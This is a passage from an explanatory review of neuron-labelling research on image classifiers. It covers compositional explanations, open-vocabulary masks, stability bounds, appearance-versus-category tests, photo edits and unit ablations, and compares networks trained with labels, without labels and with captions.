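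The ranges below the top also affect the classifier's output. When La Rosa and colleagues masked the top 0.5% of activations, 12.9% of the predictions changed. Masking one of the five ranges instead changed between 9.7% (the lowest) and 13.8% (the highest). The 2020 labels describe a small set of activations that has a large effect for its size, but other ranges affect the predictions about as much.

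### Streets, then particular streets

In layers with ReLU, the labels often become more specific as the activation rises, which La Rosa and colleagues call progressive specialization. Low activation ranges match general concepts such as building or sky, and high ranges match particular objects. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in all the ranges they illustrate, but the context becomes more specific from one range to the next. They also noticed that the lower activations cover the surroundings of the object that produces the highest ones.

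Enlarging the activation map may cause part of this pattern. If one cell of the 7-by-7 grid has the value 10 and its neighbour has 0, interpolation fills the space between them with values from 10 down to 0. Each peak therefore has a ring of intermediate values around it, even if the unit responds only to the object at the centre. For example, a unit that responded only to cars would have a lot of road in its middle ranges. An untrained network doesn't control for this, because its peaks don't fall on particular objects. Assigning cells to ranges before enlarging the map would reduce the problem.

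With that caution, the lower ranges could help explain a group. Suppose a unit's highest range matches sinks, toilets and bathtubs. If the unit responds to white curved surfaces, somewhat lower ranges should match other pale, rounded things, such as crockery. If it responds to bathroom fixtures as a category, those ranges should match coloured or oddly shaped fixtures. Broden has no labels for most of these distinctions, so someone would have to look at the images.

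La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and counted a unit as free of polysemanticity only if its labels were related across all activation ranges. About 85% failed. Unit 368, for example, had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. They call the evaluation subjective and the numbers only an indication.

The 85% doesn't show that lower activations are more mixed than the highest ones, even though it is far above the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations alone. It counts units with a mixed label in any of five activation ranges. If each range independently had a 31% chance of a mixed label, $1 - 0.69^5$, or 84%, of units would have at least one.

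La Rosa and colleagues also don't say how their count treats unspecialized ranges. Only about 7% of the ResNet-18 units have a specific label for their lowest range, yet 15% of the inspected units passed. If the two samples are similar, at least half of the units that passed had an unspecialized label, such as "black OR blue OR grey", for their lowest range. La Rosa and colleagues must have either disregarded such labels or accepted them as related to the rest.

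The number of ranges is also a choice. With ten or fifteen, many labels repeated from range to range, and fewer than about 30% were new. Five ranges seem to capture most of what this method can find, though a unit divided into fifteen ranges still has more chances to fail the test.

### The missing name for vertical rails

Whatever score or range is used, a unit can only be given labels that are in the inventory. This is why Mu and Andreas's unit for vertical rails has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The number of units classed as "perceptual only" therefore partly reflects gaps in the inventory. For each of these 28 units, the grouped concepts share a visible property that either has no label or has one that scores worse than a list of objects.

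The second possibility would remain even with perfect annotations, because IoU penalises widespread properties. If rails covered 5% of all pixels and half of the unit's mask lay on them, the IoU between the two would be only 0.05.

La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, replaced the human annotations with masks made by a model, so that users can choose their own concepts. The method has four steps:

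1. The user writes one or more lists of concept names. Separate lists can hold different levels of detail, such as objects, parts and colours.
2. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can mark image regions from a text description, processes the images once for each list. It gives every pixel the most likely name in that list. The main experiments use a model called CAT-Seg.
3. The program turns the result into one mask per concept and runs the usual formula search.
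4. The user looks at the labels, adds or removes names, and has the masks for the affected list made again.

The test used the 512 units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with the validation images of ADE20K and its standard list of 150 concepts. In the highest of five activation ranges, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with human annotations. This difference is small compared with the standard deviation across units, which was 0.044 in both cases, so the fit is about the same.

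The labels changed more than the scores. From the lowest range to the highest, the two sets of explanations shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their labels. Agreement was lowest in the highest range, which the 2020 verdicts are based on. It was high in the lower ranges partly because the search tends to return the same uninformative labels there.

Some label changes don't affect whether the group label holds up. One unit's label went from "CD player" to "video player", and both names probably refer to the same equipment. La Rosa and Gilpin tried to reconcile such differences by replacing concepts with a shared WordNet hypernym, repeating this until the list shrank from 150 names to 101. Only 4% of the concepts could be unified this way. Another 8%, such as traffic lights and roads, appeared together in more than three quarters of the relevant images, 17% appeared together in more than half,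 and 19% rarely or never did.

Other changes come from mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Such errors can hide a grouping by appearance, because the model is likely to confuse things that look alike. Suppose a unit responds to tall upright boxes. Human annotations would list different objects, showing that only their shape connects them. If the segmentation model labelled them all "arcade machine", the unit would seem to respond to a single kind of object.

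### What raters thought of the new labels

La Rosa and Gilpin recruited 100 people with experience of AI evaluation tasks through Prolific, a platform for paid studies, and excluded three who finished too quickly. The participants saw an explanation and image regions that activated a unit in its highest range. They rated, from 1 (none) to 5 (all), how many of the explanation's concepts appeared in the regions (alignment), had the right level of detail (precision), and were informative for the classifier's task (relevance).

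| Classifier and source of masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, human annotation | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes, model with a fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes, open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds, human annotation of other images | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds, model with a fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds, open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

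For the scene classifier, the differences between human annotation and the open vocabulary are not statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that people preferred either. The study also didn't compare the methods directly, because participants rated each explanation separately and saw different units for each method.

The open vocabulary gave clearly more relevant labels for a classifier of bird species. The bird photographs had no suitable human annotations, so the comparison method had to use ADE20K and returned labels such as "pool table" for some units. The fixed-vocabulary model included "bird" in every explanation.

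That label received the highest alignment score, 3.83. Participants rated it as highly precise even when the visible regions showed only heads or only wings. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest that inexperienced raters find it hard to penalise "bird" in a set of bird photographs. Anyone who sorts units by hand could make the same mistake and accept a category name that fits every picture when the unit responds to only one part or pattern. The participants also saw only regions where the unit was highly active, so this kind of study can't show that a unit called "sinks" doesn't respond to most sinks.

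### From a list of objects to one property

In principle, the open-vocabulary method could turn a "perceptual only" group into a single named property. A user who suspected that the shared property was vertical rails could add "vertical rails" to the concept list, generate masks for it and rerun the search. The search would use the new concept only if it improved the IoU. This improves on the 2020 sorting, in which no program checked the person's summary.

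La Rosa and Gilpin refine the label of unit 1 in this way. The label contained "trade name", but the unit's strongest regions seemed to show shops, for which ADE20K's standard list has no name. To find such gaps, they display images in which the unit is active but the undisputed part of its formula doesn't apply. After they added the missing names, the new concepts entered the formula and the IoU rose from 0.093. The increase alone is weak evidence, since the search had more names to choose from. The search's selection of the particular name a person had proposed is more persuasive.

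Patterns are harder to segment than objects such as shop windows. The segmentation models learned from descriptions in a fixed form, such as "a photo of a cat", which suits objects but sounds unnatural for a texture or a direction of lines. La Rosa and Gilpin found that changing this form made both the masks and the explanations worse. They show one unit for which human annotation and the segmentation model led to different concepts, although the images shared a visible pattern that the concept list didn't name. They say that handling such patterns will require further progress in segmentation.

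Properties attached to an object are more promising. The lists for the bird classifier included coloured parts, shapes and patterns, such as a curved bill or a solid-coloured breast. "Cradle rail" might therefore work better than "vertical rails", but labels like it would separate the objects that the property was supposed to group.

Rails would also need a separate list. The model gives each pixel one name per list, so in a shared list it would have to label a rail on a cradle either "rail" or "cradle". In a separate list, every pixel that isn't a rail still needs a name, and generic names like "background" and "other" work well only with some models. For now, the method lets a person propose a visual property, but the masks are least reliable for the properties that "perceptual only" units tend to share.

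### Would other images give the same label?

A label also depends on which photographs happened to be in the image set. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the image set as a random sample and ask how far a measured score can be from the score on all possible images. For IoU, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error for every concept in an inventory of size $|C|$ is at most

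$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images in which the unit is active or the concept is present. The true score of the chosen concept is then at most $2r$ below that of the best concept. Since a larger choice gives chance more opportunities, $r$ grows with $|C|$.

Yan and colleagues tested labels made of one concept, but the bound also applies to formulas, because they too form a finite set of candidates. The table shows the bound for the 2020 search with $\delta = 0.05$, under the generous assumption that all of the roughly 22,000 images count towards $n$.

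| Maximum length | Number of candidates | Possible loss, $2r$ | Mean measured IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,105 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 12 billion | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 10 | over $10^{34}$ | 0.09 | 0.10 |

At length 10, the possible loss is nearly as large as the average score. The comparison is rough, because the theorem uses one value per image while the 2020 IoU counts pixels. The bound is also pessimistic, because it treats the candidates as if they had nothing in common, although millions of formulas differ by a single rare concept. The theory therefore guarantees very little about the ten-concept formulas that Mu and Andreas sorted, though the table doesn't show that those formulas are wrong.

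Detection Accuracy is especially hard to estimate for rare concepts. It is close to what Yan and colleagues call recall, for which $n$ includes only the images that contain the concept. Makinwa and colleagues accepted concepts with as few as five images, and with five images the 95% bound is ±0.61. In simulations with a concept present in one image in a thousand, recall converged much more slowly than IoU.

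Yan and colleagues also offer a practical test that works with any labelling method. It draws a new image set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some images appear several times and others not at all, and then labels the unit again. After 100 repetitions, it collects the most frequent labels until they account for at least 95 of the runs. The unit's label is stable if only one label is needed to reach that threshold.

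They applied this to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using two labelling methods. Network Dissection, introduced by Bau and colleagues in 2017, gave more stable and more concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to choose a description. Its labels varied more and included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection is more stable because it uses the location of each concept in the image.

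A proof gives a lower limit on the probability that the collected set contains the right concept, under two assumptions. The right concept must be in the inventory, and its true score must exceed every other concept's by a fixed margin. The unit for vertical rails violates the first assumption. A unit that responds about equally to sinks and toilets violates the second, because neither concept scores clearly higher. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the units that need a group to describe them. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent samples, although they all reuse the same photographs.

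For groups, the resampling itself is more useful than the guarantee. If a unit's formula alternated between "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and "sink OR toilet OR countertop", the exact label would be unstable, but a person might give both the same verdict. If it alternated between "pillow OR bed" and "pillow OR pool table", the verdict would be unstable too. Even the faster beam search takes about two minutes per unit, so a hundred runs for each of 128 units would take about 18 days on one machine. People would then have to judge the distinct formulas.

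### Responses to something missing

All these checks compare a unit with concepts present in the image, but what is missing may also affect its response. Mu and Andreas summarised unit 25 as "empty corridors" and unit 37 as "empty halls/rooms", and placed both among the units whose concepts are related only by appearance. Annotators do not mark emptiness, which is an absence of people or furniture.

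The operator AND NOT can't restrict a formula to corridors without people, because it works on pixels. "Corridor AND NOT person" removes the people from corridor photographs but keeps the floor and walls around them. Only excluding a scene label removes whole photographs. If a unit responded to corridors only when nobody was in them, the search would probably return a list of places that are usually photographed empty, and the list could look like a group related by meaning.

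A first check would be to compare the unit's activation in corridor photographs with and without people. People hide part of the floor and walls, so a lower activation in the photographs with people might just mean that less of the corridor was visible. Covering the same area with luggage or plants would help tell the two explanations apart.

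## Tests that separate appearance from category

Photographs in an annotated set rarely separate appearance from category, because most bathroom fixtures look alike. An experimenter can separate the two by showing the unit pictures of things in the category that look different from the rest, and of things outside the category that look like its members.

### Four sets of pictures

A unit with the formula "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" might respond to bathroom fixtures as a category, or to white, smooth, curved surfaces. Combining category (bathroom fixture or not) with appearance (white, smooth and curved or not) gives four sets of pictures.

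| | White, smooth and curved | Not white, smooth and curved |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom fixtures | ordinary sinks, toilets and bathtubs | square stone sinks, steel toilets, wooden tubs |
| Other things | mixing bowls, helmets, moulded plastic chairs | suitcases, bookcases, bicycles |

The experimenter shows each thing at the same size and position on the same plain background and records the unit's activation. The next table gives the predictions of four hypotheses, with an invented result in the last row.

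| The unit responds to | Ordinary fixtures | Unusual fixtures | Look-alikes | Unrelated things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixtures of any appearance | high | high | low | low |
| The appearance, on anything | high | low | high | low |
| Either one | high | high | high | low |
| Only the two together | high | low | low | low |
| *Invented activations* | 10 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

All four hypotheses make the same prediction for ordinary fixtures and for unrelated things, and an annotated image set contains little else. The evidence comes from the two middle columns. In the invented result, the effect of category is the average difference between fixtures and other things of similar appearance. The effect of appearance is the average difference between the two appearances within a category:

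$$\text{category} = \tfrac12\big[(10-8)+(3-1)\big] = 2, \qquad \text{appearance} = \tfrac12\big[(10-3)+(8-1)\big] = 7.$$

This unit responds mainly to appearance, and slightly more strongly when the object is a fixture. The usual mask could hide that small increase. With a threshold of 7, the mask would cover the ordinary fixtures and the look-alikes but none of the unusual fixtures, so the test should use the activation values themselves.

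A result in favour of appearance is easier to interpret than one in favour of category. If a unit responds strongly to helmets and weakly to stone sinks, its response doesn't follow the category. If it responds strongly to stone sinks and weakly to helmets, it may still be detecting a visual feature that the helmets lack, such as the taps and drains that sinks and bathtubs of any material tend to have. A unit can also combine several patterns from the layer below, so it might respond to steel toilets only because the training photographs included some. The unusual fixtures should therefore look unlike anything common in the training set.

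The shared-room explanation makes the same predictions here as the category explanation, because plumbing fixtures are found in bathrooms whatever they look like. Towels, mirrors and shower curtains would distinguish the two explanations, because they are also found in bathrooms but aren't plumbing fixtures and don't look like them.

Altered pictures can help identify the visible property a unit responds to. A silhouette keeps an object's outline but removes its colour and texture, while a texture swap keeps its shape but changes its texture. *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* describes a third kind, which Long and colleagues made with a texture synthesis program. These pictures keep the local texture and coarse form of an animal or object, but people can't recognise what they show. Areas of the human visual cortex that respond more to animals than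 to objects, or the reverse, showed the same large-scale pattern for these pictures as for recognisable ones. The paper therefore warns against concluding from a response to animals that the response depends on anything abstract about being animate. The same warning would apply to a sink unit that responded just as strongly to an unrecognisable sink.

### Animals and objects shaped like animals

The closest experiments compare animals with objects made to look like them. In *The Ventral Visual Pathway Represents Animal Appearance over Animacy*, Bracci, Ritchie and colleagues (2019) assembled nine sets of three pictures. Each set has an animal, an ordinary object and a look-alike, such as a cow, a mug and a cow-shaped mug. The cow-shaped mug is in the same category as the ordinary mug but looks like the cow.

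They then measured the similarity of the 27 pictures in three ways. Fifteen adults arranged the pictures on a screen by similarity. Sixteen adults had their brain activity recorded in a scanner. For two networks, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet, the researchers compared the numbers each picture produced in the last layer. Both networks had been trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, about 40% of them animals, but not to separate living things from objects.

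The researchers correlated each set of similarities with two idealised patterns, a category pattern that groups the look-alikes with objects and an appearance pattern that groups them with animals. People's arrangements matched both patterns, but matched the category pattern better. The networks matched only the category pattern. Activity in the part of the visual cortex that processes objects matched the appearance pattern better. The activity for a cow mug was closer to the activity for a cow than to the activity for a mug, even when people were asked to report whether the picture showed a living animal. Chen, Leys and colleagues (2023), in *The representational dynamics of the animal appearance bias in human visual cortex*, recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that the likeness to animals appears first. Signals that reflect what the look-alike really is are weaker and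 come later.

These results do not establish that networks group by category and visual cortex by appearance, because a cow mug also looks like a plain mug. The two are similar in size and material, and Bracci and colleagues list shape and texture among their shared properties. A comparison of raw pixels also matched the look-alikes with their plain objects but not with their animals. The networks may have grouped the two mugs by a visible property other than the one that makes people think of a cow.

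*A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (Duyck, Costantino and colleagues, 2024) tested several of the possible reasons for the difference between networks and brains. The study used 99 pictures, 33 of each kind, and mostly versions of AlexNet. One version had learned from photographs whose altered textures no longer helped identify the object. This training raises the share of AlexNet's decisions that follow shape from 43% to about 73% when shape and texture conflict. The table combines results from the two studies.

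| Similarities from | Correlation with grouping by category | Correlation with grouping by animal appearance |
|---|---|---|
| People's arrangements | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| VGG-19 | 0.73 | −0.04 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.55 | −0.01 |
| AlexNet | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet trained on altered textures | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| AlexNet retrained with look-alikes as objects | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| AlexNet retrained with look-alikes as animals | 0.16 | 0.57 |
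| CLIP, trained to match images with text | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The altered textures made little difference, so reliance on texture probably doesn't explain why networks group a cow mug with the mugs. Shape could still explain it, since a cow mug usually has a handle and an opening at the top.

The two retrained versions are more informative about what the lower layers contain. Duyck and colleagues changed the weights of only the last two layers. One version learned to group the look-alikes with the animals and the other to group them with the objects, and both were correct for more than 90% of the validation pictures. The same lower layers could therefore support either grouping, and the labels determined which one appeared at the top. The size of the correlations is less informative, because the last layer of a retrained version has only two outputs, so any two pictures count as either identical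 or completely different. The layer below, which has many more units, showed similar trends with smaller effects.

### From whole layers to single units

These experiments all compare the activations of a whole layer, not of single units. A layer can group by category even if each of its units responds to a visible property.

Suppose a layer has ten units. Two respond to animal faces and eight to visible properties of mugs, such as glaze, handles and round rims. A cow activates the two face units, a mug activates the other eight, and a cow mug activates all ten. The cow mug differs from the mug in two units and from the cow in eight, so across the whole layer its activations are closer to the mug's. Yet no unit in this layer represents a category, and each face unit alone groups the cow mug with the cow.

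Anyone could run the same 27 pictures through a network and look at one unit at a time. Within each set of three, the difference between the unit's responses to the look-alike and the plain object measures the effect of animal appearance, and the difference between its responses to the animal and the look-alike measures the effect of being an animal. Nine sets are too few for searching a whole layer. A unit whose responses had nothing to do with animals would have a $1/2^9$, or 1 in 512, chance of responding more strongly to the look-alike than to the plain object in all nine sets, so about one unit in a layer of 512 would do so by chance. With 20 sets, the probability for each unit is about one in a million.

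The pictures also fill only three of the four cells, because none show animals that look like objects, such as an insect that resembles a leaf or a snake coiled like a rope. Testing a scene classifier would require different sets of pictures, built around bathrooms, bridges or whatever other concepts the unit's formula lists.

### Changing one thing in a photograph

Mu and Andreas came closer to testing particular units. For a given scene class, they found the units with the largest weights towards it, read those units' formulas, and then edited a photograph by hand to raise or lower one unit's activation. They call the results "copy-paste" examples because most of the edits paste part of one picture into another.

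Unit 483, which responds to water that is not blue, is one of the main contributors to the "swimming hole" prediction. When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". This edit tests a member of the category with a different look, since the picture still shows water and only the colour has changed. The result shows that the prediction depends on colour and not just on the presence of water.

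It says less about the unit. The class score is a weighted sum over all 512 units, so the edit changes it by

$$\Delta s_c = \sum_u w_{c,u}\,\Delta \bar a_u ,$$

and the unit for non-blue water supplies only one term of that sum. Blue water may also activate other units that favour "grotto". Mu and Andreas gave the edited pictures to three other networks trained on the same scenes, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and blue water led to "grotto" in many of the models. Those networks have different units, so their agreement can't be evidence about a particular unit in the ResNet-18. Mu and Andreas take it as a sign of a bias in the training photographs, presumably that grottoes tend to have bluer water than swimming holes.

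The igloo edit tests the opposite case, because an igloo and a clean room (a dust-free room for laboratory work or manufacturing) are both white and smooth but have almost nothing in common by category. A unit that contributes to "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed the prediction from "corridor" to "clean room". This supports grouping by appearance. The edit did not work across the other networks, so the cause is more likely to be something particular to the ResNet-18.

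But the unit could also be polysemantic, with one pattern for igloos and a separate one for clean rooms, and the paste would then work just as well. Pasting in other smooth, white things, such as a refrigerator or a plain tent, would help decide between the two explanations, as would pasting in an igloo tinted brown. If whiteness matters, the refrigerator should change the prediction and the brown igloo should not.

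In two further tests, the pasted object may share a shape with the newly predicted class. A cradle pasted into a street changed the prediction to "fire escape", and washing machines pasted into a forest path changed it to "viaduct". The cradle result fits the explanation that a unit responds to vertical rails, and the machines' round doors may resemble arches. Mu and Andreas tested how robust the changes were by varying the size and position of the pasted pictures. Very small pastes had no effect. Larger pastes of the igloo produced the intended change quite reliably, and those of the cradle less so. At some sizes and positions, the washing machines produced another class, such as "aqueduct". This was not the intended change, but it supports the explanation by appearance because aqueducts also have arches.

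Pasting in a cradle is a weaker test of whether rails matter than it seems, because "cradle" was already in the rail unit's formula. The result shows that a cradle can shift the network's prediction towards "fire escape", but not that its rails are the reason. A radiator or a row of railings would test that, since neither is in the three-concept formula. If the rails are the reason, either object should also shift the prediction towards "fire escape", and a cradle with solid sides should not.

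These examples are demonstrations, and Mu and Andreas don't report how many edits they tried or how often an edit worked. They also don't compare the igloo with another object of the same size that the unit shouldn't respond to. They warn against treating a unit's formula as causal proof. A stricter test would feed the edited photograph to the network while holding that one unit at its activations from the original photograph. If the prediction changed back, the unit would have been necessary for the change.

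### Better formulas and the classifier's accuracy

Mu and Andreas also asked whether units with better formulas are more useful to the network. For each unit, they measured how often the whole network correctly classified the images in which that unit was active. Across units, this accuracy correlates with the IoU of the ten-concept formula at $r = 0.31$ ($p < 10^{-13}$), and the correlation is stronger for longer formulas. Differences in IoU account for about 10% of the variation in accuracy ($r^2 = 0.096$).

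The correlation doesn't show that a unit with a good formula makes the network more accurate. Accuracy is measured for the whole network, and the unit may just happen to be active in images that are easy to classify for other reasons. Pool halls, for example, look much alike. A unit that responds to them could easily get a high IoU from the label "pool table", and the network might classify those photographs well even without the unit. The correlation with IoU was much weaker when Makinwa and colleagues kept only the images that also contained the labelled concept.

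Mu and Andreas ran the same analysis on a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another and found a correlation of −0.60. The concepts there were mostly single words, and a unit that such simple rules describe well is probably relying on a shortcut. The sign of the correlation therefore depends on the task and the concept inventory. The sign also can't be used to tell whether a unit groups by meaning or by appearance, because a formula can have a high IoU either way.

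### Switching units off

Setting a unit's activations to zero tests whether the network uses that unit. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that a unit's selectivity for particular classes is a poor predictor of how much overall accuracy falls without it, but a good predictor of its importance for individual classes. Studies that remove units therefore need to report accuracy for each class.

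Massidda and Bacciu did so for 27 clothing units in AlexNet, which they had linked because their concepts (clothing, garment, trousers, sweater, shirt and jersey) are close in WordNet. As a control, they removed only the units for jerseys, the most common of the six concepts. The table lists the five largest falls in accuracy in each case. Accuracy is the share of images for which the correct scene is among the network's five best guesses.

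| All 27 clothing units removed | Fall in accuracy | Only the jersey units removed | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| clothing store | 0.08 | clothing store | 0.05 |
| gift shop | 0.06 | gift shop | 0.05 |
| dressing room | 0.05 | fabric store | 0.04 |
| fabric store | 0.03 | hardware store | 0.03 |
| closet | 0.03 | castle | 0.02 |

Removing the full cluster does more damage to the "clothing store" class, and the classes it affects are easier to connect with clothes. Massidda and Bacciu conclude that such clusters group units that matter for related tasks. But the control removes fewer units, and they don't say how many. If there were fewer than 17 jersey units, each of them did more damage to "clothing store" on average than a unit in the full cluster. Removing 27 units chosen at random would have been a useful second control. The differences are also small. If Massidda and Bacciu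 used the standard validation images, with 100 per class, the difference between 0.08 and 0.05 is three photographs.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) changed sets of units in classifiers and in generators, which are networks that produce images. Removing their four units for snow, mountains, houses and trees affected recognition of ski resorts much more than removing the clothing units affected recognition of clothing stores. However, the ski resort task was easier, with only two possible answers.

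Results of this kind fit grouping by category and grouping by appearance equally well. For units in the last convolutional layer, removing a set $U$ lowers the score of class $c$ for photograph $x$ by

$$\sum_{u \in U} w_{c,u}\,\bar a_u(x).$$

How much the score falls when units are removed depends on how active they are in the photograph, not on what made them active. A ski resort contains snow, which is white and smooth, so the "snow" unit will be active in the photograph whether it responds to snow or to any bright, even surface. Removing it will lower the score by the same amount in either case. The same problem arises with clothing stores, which contain both clothes and patches of folded, coloured cloth.

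Fabric stores come closest to separating appearance from category, because cloth on a roll looks like clothing but isn't. Removing all the clothing units lowered accuracy on fabric stores by 0.03, and removing only the jersey units lowered it by 0.04. These drops slightly favour grouping by appearance. But "fabric" and "clothing" are also related in meaning, and some fabric stores probably display finished clothes.

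A generator allows a more direct test because its output is a picture. If removing the "tree" units erased bare winter trees as well as leafy ones, the units would seem to correspond to the category. If hedges and ivy disappeared but bare trees remained, the units would seem to correspond to a leafy green texture.

In a classifier, the experimenter can remove the unit and measure how the class scores change for each picture in the four sets. For the "snow" unit, these sets would include ski slopes covered in green matting and white things that are not snow, such as salt flats. If removing the unit changed the scores for salt flats but not for dirty or shaded snow, that would mean the classifier uses the unit to detect bright, even surfaces, even though the unit is labeled "snow".

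## Comparing networks trained with labels, without labels and with captions

Comparing networks trained in different ways helps to show where a unit's group of concepts came from. If a network trained without category labels has a unit that responds to sinks, toilets and bathtubs, the group must have come from the images and the task the network learned, not from labels.

### What each kind of training can teach

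Training a scene classifier with the label "bathroom" favors units that respond to sinks, toilets and bathtubs alike. Aqueducts and viaducts, however, have separate labels, so a network that can't tell them apart makes mistakes. A unit that responds to both can still help to separate them from other scenes, but no label favors grouping the two. Labels are therefore more likely to explain why a unit responds to several objects from one room than why it responds to several scenes with different labels.

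Scene classes cause another problem in the network that Mu and Andreas studied in 2020, because many of them are also in the concept inventory. For example, the network can predict "aqueduct", "viaduct" and "fire escape", and these concepts also appear in its units' formulas. A unit with a large weight towards "viaduct" helps the network only if it is active in photographs of viaducts, so the search will tend to put "viaduct" in its formula. The formula then partly repeats the training labels. Object names such as "sink" are better evidence that the network learned something by itself, because they were not training labels.

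A self-supervised network learns from a task whose answers come from the data, such as restoring the colours of a grey photograph or putting its shuffled pieces in order. It uses no category labels, but it can still learn more than appearance. If it has to predict what lies next to a patch of an image, it could learn to link sinks with toilets because they often stand side by side. People also influence the network by choosing the photographs. ImageNet has 1.2 million images that people collected for 1,000 object classes, and that selection still affects a network trained on them without the labels.

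When a network is trained with captions, a photograph and a drawing of a cat may both come with the word "cat", so the network can learn similar representations for pictures that look quite different. If a unit in such a network responds to things that don't look alike, the captions may be the reason.

### Counting units by type of concept

In 2017, Bau and colleagues compared AlexNets trained on labelled photographs with versions trained on ten self-supervised tasks. They matched each unit in the last convolutional layer to the single concept that fit it best. The units in networks trained with labels matched a larger number of different concepts, and scene labels produced more than object labels did. The self-supervised networks had many units for textures and relatively few for objects.

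MIT CSAIL published a list of units for each network, so the units can be counted by type. *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers a network trained on 205 scene classes. *48/256 units covering 21 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers one trained to predict the sound accompanying a video frame, and *37/256 units covering 13 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* covers one trained to predict the camera's motion. The layer examined in each network has 256 units.

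| Type of concept | Scene labels | Predicting sound | Predicting camera motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 51 | 7 | 2 |
| Texture | 36 | 37 | 29 |
| Scene | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Part | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Material | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| All units above the cut-off | 99 | 48 | 37 |

All three networks have about the same number of texture units, but the network trained on labels has 51 object units, while the other two have 7 and 2. The additional object units in the network trained on labels therefore don't replace texture units.

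The few object units in the other networks mostly fit those networks' tasks. Bau and colleagues suggest that recognising people and cars helps to predict sound, and the sound network has units for cars, heads and hair. Both object units in the camera-motion network respond to sky. MIT CSAIL's *60/256 units covering 16 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* lists nine object units, for sky, grass, sea and road, in a fourth network that also learned from movement. These regions are large and fairly uniform, so a unit could match any of them by colour and texture alone.

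These networks differ in more than their labels. They also learned from different images, since predicting sound requires video. The scene network on the list had trained for 2.4 million steps, eight times as long as the baseline in the paper. The mixture of units can also change when the labels stay the same. When Bau and colleagues removed dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training, the scene network developed more texture units and fewer object units.

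### Groups behind a single label

The 2017 counts don't directly show how many units respond to groups, because each unit has only one label. But Bau and colleagues illustrated two groups in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes. Unit 225 in one layer responds to horses and dogs, and unit 759 responds to jets and to white ellipsoids. Horses and dogs could be grouped by meaning, by appearance or by both, while jets and white ellipsoids are clearly grouped by appearance. They list unit 759 among their airplane units with an IoU of 0.144, which is high for a single concept. A unit can therefore match an object category well and still respond to other things that look similar.

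Texture labels may hide more groups of this kind. The program scores a texture only on images that have texture labels, ignoring the unit's responses to ordinary photographs. A unit that responds to railings, blinds and rows of books could therefore be labeled "banded" from the texture images, although a formula search on ordinary photographs would return a list of objects. Some texture units in the self-supervised networks may be the kind that Mu and Andreas classed as "perceptual only".

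People also accepted texture labels less often than object labels. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, reports ratings for another AlexNet trained on scenes. In that network's last convolutional layer, raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels for object units but only 39% of those for texture units. Based on descriptions people wrote, 114 of the 194 interpretable units in that layer responded to objects and 23 to textures. If the texture labels are equally unreliable in self-supervised networks, the table's texture row may count many units that respond to something else.

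The object labels given to units also have problems. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined units in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that Network Dissection had identified as object detectors. They found low hit rates (how often a unit responds when its object is present) and high false-alarm rates (how often it responds when the object is absent). The 51 units in the table count as object units because their strongest activations overlap with an object better than with any other concept, but many may be inactive for most examples of that object.

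### What units keep when the labels change

A stronger comparison changes the labels for a network that is already trained. Zhou and colleagues took an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's object classes and trained it further on scene classes. Of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, 139 (54%) kept the same best concept. They compared the old and new concepts of the other 117 units.

| What the old and new concepts had in common | Units | Share of the 117 |
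|---|---|---|
| Similar shape | 47 | 40% |
| Similar texture | 31 | 26% |
| Similar colour | 18 | 15% |
| Similar type of object | 13 | 11% |
| No clear similarity | 8 | 7% |

The concepts shared a visible property in 96 of the 117 units (82%) and a type of object in only 13. Unit 15, for example, responded first to white dogs and finally to waterfalls. In between, its best concept was briefly "white" and then "crystalline". Two other dog units came to respond to horses and cows, which appear in scene classes such as pastures and corrals.

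This is some of the best evidence that units depend on appearance, because the visible property usually stayed the same when the labels changed. If unit 15 had responded to white dogs and waterfalls at the same moment, its formula would clearly have been "look only".

The categories overlap. Dogs and horses are both four-legged animals, so a change from one to the other could count as a match in shape or in type. Some old categories also had little use in the new task. If pets don't help to identify scenes, a unit can't easily remain a dog unit or switch to another kind of pet. Training also changes the weights in small steps, so a unit switches more easily to something that already activates it a little. The result is therefore clearer evidence of what units are built from than of which groups a fully trained unit will form.

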